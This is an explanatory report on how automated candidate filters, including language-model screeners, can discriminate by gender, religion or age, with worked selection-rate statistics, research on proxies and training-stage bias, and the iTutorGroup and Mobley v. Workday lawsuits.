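# Discrimination by gender, religion or age in AI candidate filtering, and how audits can detect it

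## How automated candidate filters work and what counts as discrimination

An automated candidate filter is software that scores, ranks, recommends or rejects job applicants before a person decides about them. Employers use filters largely because they receive more applications than their recruiters can read. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports an average of more than 100 candidates per job posting. Many countries forbid employers to disadvantage applicants because of protected characteristics such as gender, religion or age. An employer can break this rule deliberately, by configuring a filter to reject a group, or unintentionally, by using a filter that rewards something one group has less often than another. Applicants seldom learn how a filter scored them, so finding out whether it discriminates usually requires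 an audit, which is a systematic test of its decisions.

Estimates of how many employers use such software depend on what they count. *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), a survey by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, found that 27% of organizations use AI in recruiting. This figure covers more than filtering, since SHRM lists writing job postings and scheduling interviews among the most common uses, along with screening and matching résumés. SHRM surveyed its own research panel in December 2025 (1,908 people according to the main text, 1,722 according to the methodology note) and did not weight the answers to represent employers in general. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% use AI somewhere in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) repeats a much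 higher figure from an earlier source, that over 90% of US employers use "hiring algorithms" to screen or rank applicants. That phrase can cover simple keyword software that a personnel manager might not call AI, which may explain part of the gap.

### One application, from form to decision

Suppose a woman applies online to manage a delivery company's depot. The form opens with knockout questions about whether she has a driver's license and the right to work in the country. Answering no to either ends her application, however good the rest of it is. Some employers have a chatbot ask these questions. Others use the answers to rank applicants instead of rejecting them, for instance by putting those with more years of experience at the top.

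If she gets through, a résumé parser converts her document into database fields such as employers, job titles, dates, degrees and skills. Mistakes at this point carry forward, so if the parser misses one of her jobs, every later step works from an incomplete record.

Next the filter turns the record into a score or a place in a ranking. Bommasani and colleagues describe this step for pymetrics, a vendor whose applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The model for each position converts a person's gameplay into a number between 0 and 1. In the version the researchers analyzed, a score above 0.5 becomes "recommend" and a score below it becomes "do not recommend," so applicants with nearly identical scores, such as 0.49 and 0.51, receive opposite labels. On average pymetrics recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants.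 Some of its clients preferred to see results marked red, yellow or green, or sorted into five tiers. The company also kept the gameplay data and used them again if the person applied to another of its clients' positions within 330 days, so one poor performance could affect more than one application.

The last step is human review, where a recruiter formally makes the decision and the filter only advises. But Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection in the pymetrics data, because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, more than anyone could have read. Filters have less influence when fewer people apply. Earlier research that they cite found that in smaller pools, applicants in the bottom half of the ranking still made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time.

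Fabris and colleagues divide hiring into sourcing (finding candidates), screening, selection and the later evaluation of those hired. Most filtering happens at screening, but a vendor can use the evaluations, and the record of who stayed and who left, to build the next filter.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filters apply fixed rules. A person sets the requirements, such as a license or the word "logistics" in the résumé, and the software checks whether each applicant meets them. Anyone who can see the rules can work out why an applicant failed and trace an unfair result to a rule that somebody chose.

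A classifier learns from examples instead. For each client, pymetrics used the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of suitable candidates, and random profiles from its database as examples of everybody else. It then trained a model to separate the two sets using the combination of features that best distinguished them. A new applicant's score therefore measures how closely she resembles the chosen employees. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to answer the separate question of validity, which is whether she would do the job well. The employer influenced the result mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples.

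Other filters compare the résumé with the job description and rank applicants by how similar the two texts are. Basic versions count shared keywords. More elaborate ones convert each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings, and measure the distance between the lists. These filters don't need to learn from data on past employees, but their scores depend heavily on how applicants describe themselves. Two people who did the same work can score differently because one wrote "led" and the other wrote "helped with."

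The newest kind of filter uses a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, to judge applicants. The employer or vendor gives the model a job description and either asks it to score one résumé or asks which of several applicants to interview. This is easy to set up because the model is already trained, but for the same reason the employer has little idea what shaped its outputs. They depend partly on the original text and partly on post-training, the later stage in which developers train the model to follow instructions and norms of conduct. The answer can also change with the wording of the instruction, or from one run to the next. A pymetrics model, by contrast, always gives the same gameplay the same score, so Bommasani and colleagues could calculate what results applicants would have received for positions they never applied to.

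Real products often combine these methods. Fabris and colleagues describe ranking tools that mix machine learning with keyword matching and plain sorting. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary of the pymetrics research by the same team, notes that vendors are now building tools on language models and on agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps by themselves. The pymetrics data end in December 2022, so they are good evidence about trained classifiers but very little about these newer tools.

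### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment, which European law calls direct discrimination, means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. An employer commits it by setting a filter to reject everyone who gives their religion as Islam, even if the filter rejects only one applicant. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination, equates disparate treatment with intentional discrimination in *Select Issues* (2023), its nonbinding guidance on hiring software. That description fits an employer who writes such a rule, but it fits less well when a model has learned the same pattern from data and nobody at the company knows.

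Disparate impact concerns rules that look neutral. Suppose a filter rejects anyone who has spent more than a year out of work. The rule doesn't refer to gender, but if more women than men have taken time off to raise children, it rejects more women. This is disparate impact if the employer cannot justify the rule by the needs of the job. The European counterpart, indirect discrimination, is similar but not identical.

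The US version goes back to a Supreme Court case about race, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was closely related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that the requirements were unlawful anyway.

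The Justice Department opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) sets out the three steps of a current US disparate-impact claim, though it goes on to argue that liability for effects alone is unconstitutional. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective but less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

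Whether a less discriminatory alternative exists matters more with software than it did with paper tests. The EEOC pointed out that developing an algorithm may itself produce several versions that work about equally well, and that an employer may be liable for passing over a less discriminatory one.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Testing for disparate impact starts with comparing how often the filter passes applicants from each group. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, and the women's impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

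Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny, as this filter's would. The rule comes from guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC now plans to rescind them, according to the National Law Review. A low ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the filter measures something the job requires. A ratio above 0.8 does not clear an employer either, and the EEOC itself called the rule "merely a rule of thumb."

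One reason for caution is chance. Bommasani and colleagues flag a position only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is also statistically significant, which they check with a standard formula:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *s* is each group's selection rate, *n* is its number of applicants, and *p̂* is the selection rate of both groups together. If the filter's true pass rate were the same for both groups, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in twenty. The table applies the formula to the example above and two variations on it.

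| Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.15 |
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.08 |

With 20 applicants in each group, a ratio of 0.70 could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each group, a ratio that comfortably satisfies the four-fifths rule is almost certainly not due to chance, and 500 more women would have passed at the men's rate. Under the guidelines that the EEOC (2024) applies, smaller gaps can still count when they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms." Larger gaps may not count when they rest on small numbers or when special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical. For example, an employer that advertises widely to women may attract many who lack the qualifications, which will lower its ratio even though the filter has not changed.

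The impact ratio can hide a large difference in rejection rates when nearly everyone passes. If 95% of men and 90% of women pass, the ratio is about 0.95, yet the filter rejects women twice as often as men.

Under the guidelines, federal agencies also look first at the whole selection process for a job. If the final result shows no adverse impact, they will usually not take action over a single component, such as the filter, though the guidelines list exceptions. An employer that checked only its final hires would therefore miss a filter that screened out women at a high rate if later interviews offset the disparity.

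The four-fifths rule was written to cover gender, but not religion or age. It applies to "any race, sex, or ethnic group," and the guidelines that contain it leave religion out of their recordkeeping provisions and expressly exclude age discrimination, which comes under a separate US law. Researchers can reasonably use the same ratio to describe a gap for older applicants or for Muslims, but the 0.8 threshold is then a convention borrowed from the rule.

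### Two ways to audit a filter

In a matched-résumé test, also called a correspondence audit, the auditor submits applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a woman's first name in place of a man's, and compares the decisions. Outsiders can do this without the employer's help because the test needs only a way to submit applications. Auditors can also run it at scale. The largest earlier study of hiring decisions known to Bommasani and colleagues sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies.

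An outcome audit analyzes a filter's decisions about real applicants, group by group. The auditor needs the decisions and each applicant's group, which usually only the employer or the vendor can supply. Even then, the records may be incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4 million applications from pymetrics, but gender was missing for 52% of applicants and race for 60%. They tabulate applicants' gender, race and country, but not religion or age.

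A matched-pair test and an outcome audit can give different results for the same filter, and both results can be correct. The rule against a year out of work treats the man and the woman in a matched pair alike because their work histories are identical. The matched-pair test would therefore show no difference, while an outcome audit would show women passing less often. If a filter instead takes points off for women's names, at a company whose female applicants happen to be better qualified than the men, the selection rates could come out equal. The outcome audit would then show no difference, but the matched-pair test would reveal the penalty.

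## How a filter picks up gender, religion or age without being given them

A filter can score applicants differently by gender, religion or age even when the employer withholds that information from it. For this to happen, something else in the application has to act as a proxy for the withheld trait, and the filter has to give that proxy weight. Sometimes a person sets the weight by writing a rule. In a classifier, the weight comes from the training examples and the outcome that the developers chose to predict. In a language model, it can also come from web text or post-training.

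### Proxies in an ordinary application

The easiest proxy for gender is a first name. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting on the job board Jobindex, inferred the gender of users who had not stated it. It assigned each of them the gender most common for their first name in about 600,000 pairs of names and self-reported genders. The purpose was to measure bias, but a filter that is given names can learn the same pattern.

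A résumé can still reveal gender after the name is deleted, for example by mentioning a women's college or a women's rugby club. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) also treats hobbies and job words such as "waitress" and "salesman" as gendered information. In German, a job title alone can be enough, because a man in sales is a *Kaufmann* and a woman is a *Kauffrau*, one of the word pairs that *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) had to neutralize. Other signs are only correlated with gender. Fabris and colleagues cite research showing that men tend to rate themselves more highly than women do, which can affect how applicants word their résumés. Women also tend to look for work within a smaller area, and caregiving leaves them with more gaps in employment.

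A filter can infer age mainly from the graduation year. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), an experiment on ten language models, used that year as its only sign of age and assumed that everyone finishes college at 22, so someone who graduated in 2000 would be 48 in 2026. If an applicant leaves the year out, a filter can still estimate her age from the date of her first job, a line such as "30 years in logistics," or expertise in software that hardly anyone has learned since the 1990s. Some of these signs are hard to remove because experience is also a qualification.

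Northern Ireland has an official list of proxies for religion. Employers there have to report on the Protestant and Catholic backgrounds of their workers and applicants. When people do not state theirs, the *Fair Employment (Monitoring) Regulations (Northern Ireland) 1999* allow the employer to infer it from their names, address, schools, courses, leisure interests and clubs, and from whether a referee is a member of the clergy or teaches at a particular school. Invest NI (2025), a public agency, still tells applicants that it may infer their background this way. The purpose is to monitor discrimination, but most of this information also appears in an ordinary application, where a filter can read it.

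Clues to an applicant's religion include languages such as Hebrew or Arabic, volunteering at a church or mosque, and availability. A knockout question that rejects anyone who can't work Saturdays will exclude observant Jews and Seventh-day Adventists, even though the form has no question about religion.

### A worked example: career gaps

Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for a job, all equally able to do it. Forty percent of the women have a career gap, compared with 10% of the men. The filter rejects anyone with a gap and passes everyone else.

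| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Rejected for a career gap | 200 | 50 |
| Passed | 300 | 450 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 90% |

The women's impact ratio is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67, well below four-fifths, although the filter isn't given anyone's gender. The gap doesn't predict gender very well. Guessing "woman" for every applicant with a gap and "man" for everyone else would be right for 200 women and 450 men, or 65% of all applicants. So a fairly weak proxy can produce a large disparity if the filter relies on it heavily.

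Removing a field labeled "career gap" may not help, because a learned filter can still calculate the gap if it receives the start and end dates of each job.

The example assumes that a gap has no bearing on ability. A real employer may not know whether that is true, and it matters because the law can permit a disparity that comes from job-related qualifications. *PopResume* (2026) proposes an audit that separates the disparity due to such qualifications from the disparity due to proxies. Someone must first decide which information counts as a qualification and which as a proxy.

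*BiasLab* (2026) presented ten language models with opposing statements about whether candidates with career gaps perform as well as others, and on balance all ten favored the view that they do. But the study measured stated positions, and a model that favors this view might still mark down a résumé with a gap. The researchers also note that studies of employment gaps mostly concern hiring and pay rather than performance, so the models' position is not an established finding.

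Some proxies for a protected group also predict what the employer wants to know. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, gave the EEOC the example of Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit and found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Evolv dropped the measure because segregated housing can make distance a proxy for race, but other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strongly a useful predictor must correlate with a protected group before an employer should give it up.

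### Learning from past decisions

In the career-gap example a person wrote the rule, but a classifier can learn a similar one if its developers train it to reproduce earlier hiring decisions, whether or not those decisions were fair. Barocas and Selbst explain that if an employer's recruiters consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges, the model can learn to do the same. It doesn't need data showing that the colleges admit only women.

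Even when past decisions were fair, a filter can disadvantage people from a group that is rare in its training examples. Suppose an employer trains a filter on 100 successful employees, of whom 95 are young and five are older, and the older ones succeeded with different credentials. A model that recognizes all the young employees as successful but none of the older ones still gets 95% of these examples right, so training does little to make it learn what the older five have in common. New applicants with backgrounds like theirs will then score poorly. Real training groups can be even smaller; pymetrics' minimum is 50 employees.

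The best-known case of a filter that learned to disadvantage women is an experimental tool at Amazon. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Amazon began the work in 2014 to automate its search for talent. One source said the company wanted a tool that could pick the top five candidates to hire from 100 résumés. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built 500 models for particular job functions and locations and taught them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

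Amazon trained its recruiting tool on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company realized that the tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool lowered a résumé's score if it contained the word "women's," for instance in a line about captaining a women's chess club. It also marked down graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. It gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants shared, such as writing various kinds of code. According to one source, it favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, including "executed" and "captured."

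Amazon edited the programs to treat the penalized terms neutrally, but this did not restore confidence, because the models might find other ways of sorting candidates that were just as discriminatory. For example, an engineer looking for gendered words would have no reason to delete the verb "executed", because it does not explicitly refer to gender.

Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random, according to Dastin's sources. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

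Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates." But the sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations, though they never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them, and it did not elaborate. Afterward, one source said, Amazon kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. Another said a new team was trying again, this time with a focus on diversity.

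The report gives no selection rates, so readers cannot calculate how much the tool disadvantaged women. It also doesn't specify what outcome the models learned to predict, so the cause remains partly unknown. A shortage of women's résumés would lead a model to penalize the word "women's" only if the model was also trained to predict an outcome that was worse for résumés with that word, such as past hiring decisions, or if it scored candidates by their resemblance to past candidates, who were mostly men.

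### What remains after the gendered words are gone

A few months after the Amazon story, *Bias in Bios* (2019) measured how much information about gender remains in a text after the obvious gender words are deleted. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence that named each person's occupation and trained three classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. The first used only which words appeared, the second averaged numerical representations of the words, and the third was a neural network that read the words in order.

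The researchers then compared how often each classifier recognized men and women who really did have a given occupation. With names and pronouns left in, the word-based classifier recognized 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Among the surgeons whom the classifier correctly identified, their share was lower:

$$\frac{0.146 \times 0.545}{0.146 \times 0.545 + 0.854 \times 0.71} \approx 0.116$$

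A recruiter who used this classifier to find surgeons would therefore start from a list that was 11.6% female. Across occupations, the classifiers tended to do worse on whichever gender was already in the minority. In a simulation where the people correctly identified in one round became the candidates for the next, the minority's share kept shrinking.

Next the team deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr." and "Ms." The gender gaps shrank and the classifiers stayed about as accurate, but large gaps remained in some occupations. The correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women was between 0.82 and 0.86 before the deletion, depending on the classifier, and still between 0.71 and 0.74 after it.

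To test whether the edited text still revealed gender, the researchers trained new models to guess it. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that the models could not just guess that a nurse was a woman. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The word-based model reached 65.5% and the neural network 68.2%, about as accurate as guessing gender from the career gap in the earlier example.

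The words that helped the neural network most were "women," "husband," "mother," "woman" and "female." When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed names and pronouns, the network that predicted occupations put more emphasis on the word "women." This suggests it was using the word as a substitute, though emphasis inside a network is only a rough guide to what causes its predictions. A longer deletion list would have removed these five words, but so many words in the biographies correlated with gender that deleting them all was not feasible.

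Recognizing a person's occupation is simpler than judging applicants, and these classifiers are old. In a newer study of real applications, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 pairs of résumés and jobs before nine language models scored them. The impact ratios for gender still ranged from 0.85 to 0.997. For race, the lowest-scoring group's ratio ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. These differences may reflect both proxies and how well the applicants suited the jobs, and the study can't show how much each contributed. The researchers work for Eightfold, a vendor that was comparing the models with its own product.

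Withholding the characteristic also makes the filter harder to check. An employer that never records gender cannot compare the selection rates of women and men. The legal scholar Cofone points out in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that an employer avoids disparate treatment by ignoring protected characteristics but has to consider them to avoid disparate impact.

### Choosing what to predict

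The developers of a classifier have to define "good employee" by something measurable, because no database records that quality directly. Barocas and Selbst stress that reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and that each one can affect protected groups differently.

Filters are often trained to predict tenure, meaning how long a person stays, because replacing employees is expensive. Fabris and colleagues point out that women and other groups who face more harassment and discrimination at work may leave sooner. The filter can then give lower scores to new applicants who resemble them, even if the earlier employees left because of how they were treated at that employer.

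Stereotypes about competence can lower supervisors' performance ratings of women. Supervisors may also give higher ratings to employees with whom they have a good personal relationship, which hurts groups with few members in management. Promotions have the same problem, because a company that has rarely promoted women will have few women among its examples of success.

If the ratings used to train a filter are biased, a filter that predicts them accurately will reproduce the bias. Checking its scores against next year's ratings will still make it look valid, and collecting more data of the same kind will not fix this.

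### Associations learned from web text

Before a language model receives any résumés from an employer, developers train it to predict text, much of it from the web. In this stage, called pre-training, the model learns which words tend to occur together, and these patterns include stereotypes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes earlier research in which numerical representations of words linked men's names with careers and women's names with family. In the paper's own test of six small language models, job postings with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the recommendation scores of female candidates. The candidates' profiles stated their gender, so the experiment shows how an association can affect a hiring score, but not that the models would have inferred gender from a proxy.

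Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied when such associations arise by testing more than 780 versions of language models saved at different points in training. Each test measured which of two nearly identical sentences, one stereotyped and one not, the model assigned a higher probability. In one model, OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply within roughly the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was acquiring basic language ability. Stereotyped pairings that were more common in the training text tended to produce stronger preferences. This correlation was absent before training began but consistently present from about step 2,000, very early in training.

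Dropping the worst sources of text can reduce one bias while increasing another. When developers left out text from Reddit, a discussion site, the gender scores moved closer to neutral on both of the study's tests. But removing any one of the sources they tried, Reddit included, raised the score for religious stereotypes on one test.

### Preferences introduced in post-training

Yahia and colleagues found that overall stereotype scores stayed fairly stable through post-training, but studies of hiring decisions have found larger changes. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten models with their pre-trained versions and found that post-training enlarged a preference for women. Bone and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that post-training lowered older applicants' chances in eight of ten models. Gao,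 Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, also suspect that post-training contributes to a preference for women, because the one 2023 model they tested favored men while most later models favored women. Their evidence for this cause is weaker because they compared only finished models, which differ in many ways besides post-training.

These results are compatible with stable stereotype scores, because a model can assign a high probability to a stereotyped sentence without using the stereotype to choose between applicants. Before post-training, the models in the study by Wang and colleagues hardly responded to applicants' qualifications, so their choices were close to random. Post-training made them much more responsive to the details of a profile, including the applicant's group. Existing stereotypes alone cannot explain the resulting bias, however, because they would be expected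 to favor men in many jobs, and the finished models favored women.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Bone and colleagues examined versions of the Olmo model saved after each post-training step and traced the increased bias against older applicants to supervised fine-tuning. That step also most improved the model's ability to choose applicants by their qualifications, so an employer who used the earlier version to avoid the bias would lose much of what made the model useful.

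The content of the example answers used in fine-tuning may affect how a model treats different groups in hiring. Wang and colleagues searched the safety portion of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data for material about women, Black people and disabled people. They found the least material arguing for the equality of disabled people. Post-training worsened the model's treatment of disabled people in hiring but improved its treatment of the other two groups. This fits the idea that a model applies general lessons about fairness to hiring, but the evidence is limited to three groups and one set of training data, and does not cover age or religion.

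Later training steps often use a reward model, a second model that scores the language model's answers so that the language model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a reward model identical answers and changed only the gender in the prompt. The answers scored higher when the prompt described a man. That bonus alone would teach the language model little, because training compares answers to the same prompt and all of them receive it. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers that the language model had originally written for a person of the gender in the prompt. Training on those scores would reward the language model for answering men and women differently.

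How much this matters for a filter may depend on whether gender is visible. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write short narratives about people in various occupations. Post-training changed the narratives about men and women in different ways when the prompt stated the person's gender. Most of that difference disappeared when the model had to assume a gender, and the occupation had far more influence on the writing.

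## What court and enforcement records show: iTutorGroup and Workday

Two US lawsuits allege that candidate filters discriminated by age. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, the EEOC alleged that a tutoring business had programmed its application software to reject people above a certain age. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that AI features used by many employers put people over 40 at a disadvantage, but they have not identified a rule that mentions age. iTutorGroup settled in 2023 and the Workday case is still under way, so no court has decided whether either company discriminated.

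### An age limit in the software

iTutorGroup was the brand name of three companies that sold online English lessons to students in China and hired tutors in the United States to teach them. Announcing the settlement, the EEOC (2023) said the software had automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, more than 200 applicants in all. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023), the order that put the settlement into effect, gives the limits as "over" 55 and "over" 60, which would leave out a woman of exactly 55.

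An applicant exposed the age limit by applying twice. According to the EEOC's complaint, as reported by the human resources trade publication HR Dive, she entered her real date of birth and the software rejected her immediately. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent date of birth, and iTutorGroup offered her an interview.

She had in effect run a matched-résumé test with a single pair. One pair is usually weak evidence, because two recruiters may disagree about identical applications. But an instant rejection suggests software, and a fixed rule gives the same result every time. Her test couldn't locate the age limit, which might have been anywhere between the two ages she gave, or show that men had a different one. Finding that out takes many more applications or access to the company's records, which the EEOC can legally demand.

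Many commentators called the iTutorGroup case the EEOC's first about AI discrimination in hiring. The law firm Seyfarth points out in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the software asked for a date of birth and applied a cutoff. The alleged fixed rule is plain disparate treatment, so the EEOC did not need to compare selection rates or argue about proxies.

The alleged rule also discriminated by gender, since it rejected a woman of 57 and passed a man of the same age. Comparing all female applicants with all male applicants could easily fail to reveal this if few were in their late fifties. The EEOC sued only under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), the federal law that protects workers aged 40 and over, but the consent decree also forbids screening by sex.

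iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to people it had allegedly rejected because of age in March and April 2020. If 200 of them had claimed equal shares, each would have received $1,825, half of it as back pay. The decree bars the companies from asking for a date of birth before they make a job offer, except to check that an applicant is over 18. If they start hiring US tutors again, they must invite the rejected applicants to reapply, interview those who do, and give the EEOC a detailed explanation whenever they don't offer one of them a job. The companies told the court that they no longer used US tutors and had no plans to, so these duties may never take effect. The decree lasts at least five years.

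iTutorGroup denied all the allegations. It also argued that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the ADEA would not protect. Because both sides agreed to settle without findings of fact, the age limits are still officially an allegation.

The case doesn't show how many other employers have such a rule. This one was discovered because the form asked for a date of birth, the software responded immediately, and one rejected applicant applied again. An employer that inferred age from graduation years and waited a week before sending rejections would be much harder to catch.

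### What Derek Mobley alleges

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes his complaint, in which he alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. His résumé hinted at his age, race and gender because it listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men.

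Mobley applied for a customer-service job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He also applied for a position at Hewlett Packard Enterprise while working there on contract. He was rejected the following month, although he says the position's requirements matched those of the job he was already doing.

Judge Rita Lin accepted it as plausible that software had rejected the applicant, because the rejection came in the middle of the night. But the timing doesn't indicate why he was rejected. A knockout question about years of experience could have screened him out just as quickly.

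A long run of rejections is also ambiguous. Suppose every application has a 3% chance of leading to an interview, whatever the applicant's age, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that someone who sends 100 applications gets no interview is

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

So about one such person in 20 would fail every time even without discrimination. Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications since September 2020, so there must be many people with records like Mobley's. Mobley would have to compare the results of older and younger applicants to show that age made a difference.

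Mobley originally accused Workday of intentional discrimination too. Only his disparate-impact claims remained after two rounds of motions to dismiss, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood. Three more named plaintiffs have since joined him and added claims of sex discrimination. Neither this case nor iTutorGroup's includes a claim about religion.

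### Whether a vendor can be responsible

Federal law against job discrimination applies to employers and employment agencies. Workday says it is neither, only a software vendor. In January 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him amend it. According to the law firm Proskauer, one problem was that he had not specified whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both.

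Mobley amended his complaint, and the EEOC filed a brief supporting him. According to Workforce Bulletin, an employment law blog, the EEOC argued that Workday's screening and referral work made it an employment agency. Workday replied that an employment agency "procures" workers, which it said it did not do.

On July 12, 2024, Judge Lin agreed with Workday on this point. She took procuring to mean finding candidates for an employer. Mobley himself said he had found the jobs on other websites, such as LinkedIn, and followed links to the employers' Workday pages. The legal publisher Mondaq notes that the complaint contained nothing to support its claim that Workday itself recruited candidates.

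But she allowed Mobley to sue Workday as an agent of the employers. The relevant laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In her view, a company can become an agent when employers hand it a job they have traditionally done themselves, such as deciding which applicants to reject. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools took part in those decisions. She considered it irrelevant that software did the work, because earlier courts had looked at which function an employer delegated, not how the agent carried it out.

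Workday argued that the law's use of "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, but doesn't make the agents themselves liable. If agents were liable, it said, a separate category of employment agencies would be unnecessary. Lin ruled that Workday had raised this too late, at the hearing, but she answered it anyway. She reasoned that the two categories cover different work, because an employment agency finds candidates, while an agent can take over the employer's choice among them.

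She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, then sells it to employers who don't know. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt too, nobody would be liable. The same would be true of a tool that secretly rejected graduates of women's colleges.

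In *Spirt*, an older case about gender, a federal appeals court held an outside company liable as the employer's agent for administering retirement benefits using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin wrote that under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

The agent theory does not cover every software vendor. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet is not its agent. By this reasoning, a vendor whose product only carried out an age limit like the one alleged at iTutorGroup would probably not be liable as an agent, though the employer would be. Whether Workday is liable as an agent therefore depends on how much its AI contributes to the result. Lin had to assume at this stage that Mobley's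 allegations were true, so she did not decide how much it contributes.

### The age collective

The ADEA lets people with similar claims sue together as a "collective," but each of them has to opt in. On May 16, 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed Mobley to notify people who might want to join. The collective covers applicants aged 40 and over who have used Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations." Applicants qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and the result fell short of a recommendation. Workday must then have passed that result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

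Much of the argument concerned Candidate Skills Match, a Workday feature that extracts skills from the job posting and the application and rates how well they match. Employers can turn it on or off. The table shows how Lin's definition applies to some typical cases.

| What happened to an application from someone aged 40 or over | In the collective? |
|---|---|
| The employer had turned Workday's AI features off | No |
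| The application failed a requirement that the employer set, with no AI score | No |
| Candidate Skills Match rated it "low" and the employer received the rating | Yes, on the judge's reading |
| Candidate Skills Match rated it "fair" or "good" and the employer received the rating | Left open |

Workday argued that nobody belonged in the collective, because its software does not recommend applicants or screen them out. Judge Lin replied that an applicant with a "low" rating could have been denied a recommendation even if the software never rejected anyone by itself.

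Workday also objected that employers choose their own features, so there was no single policy for a court to examine. Lin answered that the definition already excludes people whose applications the AI did not assess. She accepted that the effect might vary between employers, but thought statistics could still show an overall effect.

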